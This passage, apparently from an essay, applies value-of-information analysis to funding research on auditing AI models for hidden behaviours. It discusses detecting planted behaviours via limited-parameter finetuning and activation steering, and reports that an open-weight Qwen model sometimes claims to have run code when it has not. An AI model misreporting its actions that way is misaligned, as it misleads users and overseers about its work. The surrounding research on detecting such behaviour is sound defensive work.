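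Costs need the same adjustment. The feasibility study costs £601,481 regardless, but the full trial, which costs about £1 million, has only a 64 per cent chance of going ahead. The expected total is £1,241,481, or £2,282 per relapse avoided. Avoiding these relapses gains 115 QALYs, from which Glynn subtracted 31 to account for NHS spending on supporting the research. The remaining 84 QALYs cost £14,780 each.

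Approving the feasibility study commits the funder to spending only the £601,481. If a full trial proves possible, the funder can compare it with whatever else is available then. Glynn's method assumes that the feasibility study always gives the right answer, which he acknowledges is a simplification. The method also can't be used to tell whether running the full trial straight away would be better.

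By the same approach, the study of transfer in the audit example is a good investment as the first stage of a larger project, although it was worth nothing alone. Suppose it costs £30,000 and the company does it first. Half of the time, the company finds that results don't transfer and stops there. The other half of the time, it spends £120,000 on comparing the methods and gets information worth £362,000, a net gain of £242,000. The average gain is £121,000, which leaves £91,000 after paying for the study of transfer.

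The company could also compare the methods first and study transfer only if the gain were large enough to make it relevant. The chance of that is about 40 per cent, so the expected cost would be £132,000 instead of £90,000. Starting with transfer is better here because studying it costs much less. If the transfer study cost more than about 84 per cent as much as the comparison, the company should start with the comparison.

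Delay reduces value more than in Glynn's example because AI findings go out of date quickly. If the information has a half-life of one year and the study of transfer delays the comparison by six months, the project's net value falls from £91,000 to about £38,000. A one-year delay would reduce it to almost nothing. With the same half-life, results that took eight years to arrive would lose more than 99 per cent of their value.

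An alignment pilot could involve a newer auditing technique. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but allow only a small share of its parameters to change. Models that already have the behaviour hidden tend to learn it more easily. The technique distinguished five models with planted behaviours from matched models without them, which ten ordinary attempts to provoke the behaviour had failed to do.

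They also tried it on behaviour nobody had planted. An open-weight model from the Qwen family sometimes claims to have run computer code when it hasn't. With 5 per cent of the numbers free to change, the model reached 64 per cent of its full-training score for this behaviour. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which an earlier search had not found in this model, it reached zero. This is some evidence of transfer, though from very few behaviours.

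Kane and colleagues don't report how often the technique misses a hidden behaviour or raises a false alarm, and they don't compare it with other auditing methods under realistic conditions. A pilot could estimate the two error rates on a few dozen models. By Glynn's reasoning, the pilot's value would be the chance that the error rates are good enough to justify a full comparison, multiplied by the net value of that comparison, minus the pilot's cost. The pilot would be worth nothing if the comparison came too late to affect any audits.

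### Three objections

Guessed inputs can't support the precision that a figure such as 3.6 points per audit suggests, so a funder shouldn't use such figures to rank two studies worth 1.0 and 1.2. But skipping the calculation doesn't remove the guesses, as Claxton replied to a similar objection about priors. A panel that funds the audit study without a calculation is also assuming that its results will probably transfer. Writing down a 50 per cent chance of transfer lets somebody object that 20 is more realistic, and shows that the change would make the study nearly worthless. A single published figure will tend to circulate without its range, so a funder would do better to publish the range and the assumptions that would reverse its decision.

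Applicants also have a reason to be optimistic. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence (2026)* describes a tool that changes a model's internal activity to make it more honest. With this tool, an agent found 83 to 91 per cent of the hidden behaviours in two groups of Sheshadri and colleagues' models, compared with 42 to 44 per cent without steering. The best existing tool had already reached 86.6 and 82.6 per cent on the same groups, so the gain over that tool is at most about 8 points. An applicant could still reasonably describe the result as a gain of 40 points or more by comparing it with no steering. Both groups had also learned their behaviours from documents, which made them easier to audit than models trained on example conversations.

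An applicant who exaggerates the expected gain too much can lower the study's estimated value. Claiming an expected gain of 42 points, with the same standard deviation of 15, lowers the EVPI from 4.6 to 0.03, because the company should then adopt the method without a study. Raising the expected gain only from 2 to 5 points makes the decision a tie and increases the EVPI to 6.0. Claiming to be more uncertain also increases it. The funder should therefore choose the comparison method and set the prior itself, using the record of similar tools, and ask applicants for evidence before departing from that prior. It could also keep applicants' forecasts and check them against the results.

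A wider prior makes a study more valuable, which partly answers another worry, that value of information analysis will favour safe, incremental work. In the audit example with a 50 per cent chance of transfer, doubling the standard deviation from 10 to 20 points makes the study about eight times as valuable, even though the expected gain stays at 2 points. A conventional reviewer might reject the study at either standard deviation because the new method will probably fail to reach 5 points.

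However, speculative work also tends to have a low chance of transfer and a long wait for results, and the calculation penalises both. Researchers may feel marked down for things outside their control, as SWOG's investigators did about drug prices. The penalty is fair if the purpose is to improve a particular decision soon, but it is unfair to work that might create a new option or reveal a danger nobody has thought of, because the calculation leaves those benefits out. A funder could set aside part of its budget for such work and judge it separately.

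The result also depends on how the funder describes the choice. Kane and colleagues' technique needs examples of the behaviour it is meant to detect, so it can't replace a method that searches for unknown problems. A study of whether to replace the existing method would probably find the technique worthless, but a study of whether to add it could find it useful, because it might catch behaviours that the existing method misses.

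The calculation may not be worth doing for small experiments. Glynn expects his rapid method to take one to four days per proposal, mostly spent searching for inputs. Kane and colleagues' reported experiments used about 541 hours of computing on specialised chips, which would cost roughly $1,600 at an assumed $3 an hour. If the researchers are already in place, a funder could use the money for the valuation to pay for more experiments of that size instead.
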